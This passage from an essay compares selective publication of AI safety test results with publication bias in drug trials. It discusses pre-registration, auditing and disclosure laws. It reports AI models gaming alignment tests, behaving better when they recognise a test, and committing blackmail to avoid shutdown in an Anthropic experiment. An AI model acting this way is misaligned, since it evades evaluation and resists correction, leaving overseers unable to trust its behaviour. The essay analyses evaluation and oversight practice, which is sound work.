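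Some of these disclosures would have been hard to avoid. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI found that its own models were probably responsible, and an organisation whose systems have been breached may discover the intruder itself. Nobody outside the developer sees a failed test that stays on its own computers, so openness about the break-ins is only limited evidence of openness about ordinary test results.

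It is also less clear than in medicine which results a sponsor would want to hide. A drug company gains nothing when its drug fails a trial. A test in which a model breaks into a well-defended computer system is alarming, but it also shows customers and investors that the model is very capable. A developer may therefore be more willing to publish evidence of dangerous abilities than evidence that its safeguards don't work or that its model is unreliable.

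In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. This is good evidence that the tests were more than a formality, since giving up a release costs far more than adding an unfavourable paragraph to a system card.

But a developer can act on a bad result without publishing it. Developers write system cards for models they release, so a model that fails its tests badly enough may never get one. If a developer tests ten models, releases the eight that pass and shelves the other two, the system cards will show eight acceptable results and neither failure, even if each card is complete. The FDA's public files have the same gap because they cover only approved drugs.

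## What the medical evidence implies for unpublished AI evaluations

Researchers could measure the withholding of results in medicine because they had lists of the trials that had been started, outcomes specified in advance, regulators' own copies of the results, and trials of the same drugs paid for by other funders. As of late 2026, AI evaluations only partly meet these conditions.

### How far AI evaluations meet the conditions

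AI has no equivalent of a trial registry. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI research venues don't require it. A developer's computer logs probably list nearly every test it has run, since every test uses computing time, but outsiders don't normally see the logs.

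Developers name some outcomes in advance by listing in their safety policies the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. But a threshold for one of these abilities means little unless the developer also fixes how it will measure the ability. Gringras found that a model scoring 90 per cent on a test of social bias can score 99 per cent on the same questions without the multiple-choice options. If the pass mark were 95 per cent, the developer could decide whether the model passed by choosing the format.

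The closest equivalent to a regulator's file is the material Anthropic has shown METR. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR also read a private version. According to the commentator Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

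The public wording matched the company's best guess but left out much of its doubt. This is closer to the drug articles with overstated conclusions than to an unpublished trial. It is a single comparison, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic let METR read both versions.

Independent testing is the one condition that AI meets better than medicine, at least for released models. A university needs years and hundreds of patients to repeat a drug trial. Gringras tested six leading models and scored 60,112 answers. But outsiders usually get the model with its safeguards switched on, and they can't test one that the developer has shelved or uses only internally. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

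### What one clean result is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous trait. A test flags the trait 80 per cent of the time if the model has it and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The developer runs the test once and would have published either result.

The chance that the model has the trait and still passes is 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04. The chance that it lacks the trait and passes is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. If the model passes, the chance that it has the trait is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.76), or 5 per cent.

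Now suppose the developer runs three versions of the test and publishes a single clean result if it gets one. A model with the trait will produce at least one clean result with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. A model without the trait almost always will. The chance of the trait after the same published result is

0.20 × 0.488 / (0.20 × 0.488 + 0.80 × 0.9999) = 0.11

A reader who doesn't know about the other two tests will still believe 5 per cent, less than half the correct figure. Full publication would have told the reader far more:

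| Results of the three tests | Chance of the trait if the developer publishes all three |
|---|---|
| Three clean | 0.2% |
| Two clean, one flagged | 15% |
| One clean, two flagged | 93% |

The 11 per cent is the average of these figures, weighted by how often each set of results occurs. When a system card reports one clean test, readers cannot tell from the card which set of results the test came from.

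The calculation assumes that the tests are equally good, that their errors are independent, and that the developer always publishes a clean result if it has one. If all three tests always agreed, the unpublished results would add no information and the figure would stay at 5 per cent. With ten independent tests it would be 18 per cent, and with a very large number it would return to 20 per cent, because a developer could then find a clean result for any model.

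It also assumes that all three tests are run on the same model. If a developer trained three models whose traits were unrelated, tested each once and released one that passed, the chance that the released model had the trait would still be 5 per cent. In practice, versions of one model share most of their training, so a failure in one is some evidence about the others.

A fully reported test can also be too weak to settle much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change a reader's mind. Each independent clean trial multiplies the odds of the trait by

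(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the chance that the test elicits harm from a dangerous model, and q₀ is the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. In the example above, the multiplier is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

When a harm is rare, one clean answer barely changes the odds that a model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. A run of 520 clean answers would multiply the odds by 0.77, lowering a reader's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 20 per cent to 16. If the rates were one in 100 and one in 200, 138 clean answers would halve the odds. Publishing everything therefore helps most with common failures. For the rarest and most serious harms, even a complete record with many clean answers can be weak evidence of safety, and it is weaker still if the model can recognise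 a test and behave better during it.

### Where the comparison with drug trials weakens

A drug trial has a defined end. AI developers test a model, fix the problems they find and test it again, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Leaving out a failure that has since been repaired isn't the same as withholding the results of a drug trial, because users need the results for the version on sale.

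If engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes a test, it may pass because of adjustments specific to that test, not because it is safer. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game tests of alignment, which measure whether a model follows human intentions. A developer could reduce this doubt by holding back one test until the repairs were finished.

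Some AI test results are also dangerous to publish. The details of a biological test might help someone make a weapon, which is not a risk with a failed antidepressant trial. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private: it may help malicious actors, or it may be commercially sensitive. In the disclosure models, both are disadvantages of publishing, so silence from an AI developer is weaker evidence of bad news than silence from a drug company. But a developer can also use these reasons as an excuse to hide a result that is merely embarrassing.

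AI tests also change faster than rating scales for depression. OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. The change was sensible, but nobody can compare the new scores directly with earlier ones. Models change as well, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

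The result an evaluator wants also matters. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers had set out to make the models commit blackmail and kept closing off other options until it happened. Critics said this kind of research was done to get headlines. The researchers replied that extreme demonstrations help people see real dangers.

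If the critics are right, the unreported runs in such work are the harmless ones, the reverse of what happened with antidepressants. Adjusting every AI result for hidden bad news would then move some of them in the wrong direction. The incentive to withhold a result is clearer when it would trigger expensive safeguards or delay a release, and missing tests should worry outsiders most in those cases.

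### Registering and reporting tests

A register of planned tests would be the most direct way to supply the missing list. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for experiments on how AI agents behave. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full prompts, the scoring method, the main outcome and the rule for discarding unusable answers. They would also report how many prompts and models they had already tried.

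Her own simulation shows why these details matter. She tested whether language models are swayed by a number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring, and ran the experiment in 2,430 ways, far more than most drug trials would allow. Depending on the choices made, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect. A researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented their results as confirming one another.

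If developers registered their tests honestly, outsiders could count the tests that were never reported and notice outcomes that changed. However, AI tests are easy to repeat, which makes a register easier to game. A drug company can hardly run a secret 400-patient trial to find out whether it should register one. An AI developer could run a test, see that the model passes, then register the test and run it again the same day. Vaccaro's question about earlier attempts is meant to catch this, but outsiders have to trust the developer's answer unless somebody can check the logs.

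Reporting standards deal with the tests that do appear in a system card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist for tests of chemical and biological abilities after consulting 23 experts. Among other things, it asks developers to give:

- the model version and the safeguards active during the test
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score
- the results that would have counted against their conclusion, and whether they registered these in advance
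- any notable disagreement about what the results mean

The question about safeguards matters because a developer that tests only the protected model may make it look less dangerous than it would be once users found a way around the protection. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing hazardous details to an independent body, which would add a statement to the published report.

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. It also can't reveal tests that the system card omits, so a developer that ran three tests and described only one of them, but perfectly, could score well. The medical evidence also gives reason to doubt that developers will follow a checklist without enforcement, since most articles in the Oxford audit fell short of the CONSORT guidelines that their journals were listed as endorsing.

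### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor who could read a developer's internal records might find the tests that a system card left out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of computing use and internal decisions, examine the model and interview staff. An auditor could use the computing records to reconstruct a list of tests without relying on the developer to supply one.

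Such an auditor would also be better placed than an FDA inspector to detect invented results. Nobody can repeat a drug trial on the same patients in the same condition, but an auditor with the right version of a model can rerun the test. The auditor should then be able to spot a fabricated score if it differs from the new one by more than chance would explain.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. They describe the lowest as the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. A company with a clean audit today could therefore still be hiding a result, though the audit makes that less likely.

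Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity group with less access, needs approval to publish.

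METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it.

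Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is plausible for evidence about what speeds up AI research, but would be much less convincing for a failed test of a safeguard.

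Some reports are less heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, on the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can learn from a statement like this whether the evidence they can't see matters.

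Evaluators can still miss what nobody shows them, and they depend on staff who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Reuters also reported that companies and evaluators had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, which would be unlikely to encourage candour.

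Financial ties raise a further doubt, because Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. If funding effects in medicine are any guide, who controls the report may matter more than who pays for it, but Accenture has a wider commercial interest in addition to the payment.

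### Filing results with governments

A developer could also give results to an authority that keeps the hazardous parts secret. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any such assessments for models they use internally. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and evaluations before they put the model on the market.

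These rules would make it riskier for developers to tell the public one thing and officials another. California's rule on internal use could also cover some models that never get a system card. But developers choose what goes into a summary. The FDA can redo a company's analysis, whereas an authority that receives only a developer's account of its tests can't tell how many tests the developer ran.

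What filing laws such as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 can reveal depends on whether the duty to file begins when a developer plans a test or when it releases a model, whether officials get the records or a summary, and who else can read the file. Turner and colleagues could measure reporting bias because the FDA posts its reviews. If a file stays confidential permanently, only the officials who hold it can compare it with the system card, and they need the time and skill to do so.

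### Cost, gaming and immature methods

Developers may object that this would slow them down. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that teams often run and review tests under intense time pressure. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite research in which scientists said that pre-registration caused stress and lengthened projects, though they recommended it overall. The burden would be modest if developers registered only the tests they intended to cite when defending a release, not everyday debugging. They would have to choose those tests before seeing any results, because otherwise they could exempt any test that turned out badly.

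Developers could also game the rules. They might register plans too vague to violate, which is also a problem in trial registries. They might train models on the kind of test an auditor uses, or look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for auditors, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would not end gaming, but they would make it harder than it is when a developer writes and scores the test and decides whether to publish the results.

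The most serious objection is that the tests aren't good enough to standardise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Cotra worries that people are talking about "auditing" before anyone has settled on methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. A pass mark written into law in 2026 could remain in force after the test it relies on is out of date.

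That is a good argument against certifying models as safe, but a weaker one against registers. A register records what a developer planned to do and leaves the developer free to plan something better next time. Gringras had to change his study after discovering that some of his registered questions did not measure sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. He registered an addendum with new questions, kept the old ones as a comparison and explained the mistake in the paper.

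Cotra instead proposes making the evidence public, so that researchers can argue over what it means while the methods are still developing. This would suit an immature science better than a verdict from one evaluator, however independent. It would also require developers to release the kind of material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.
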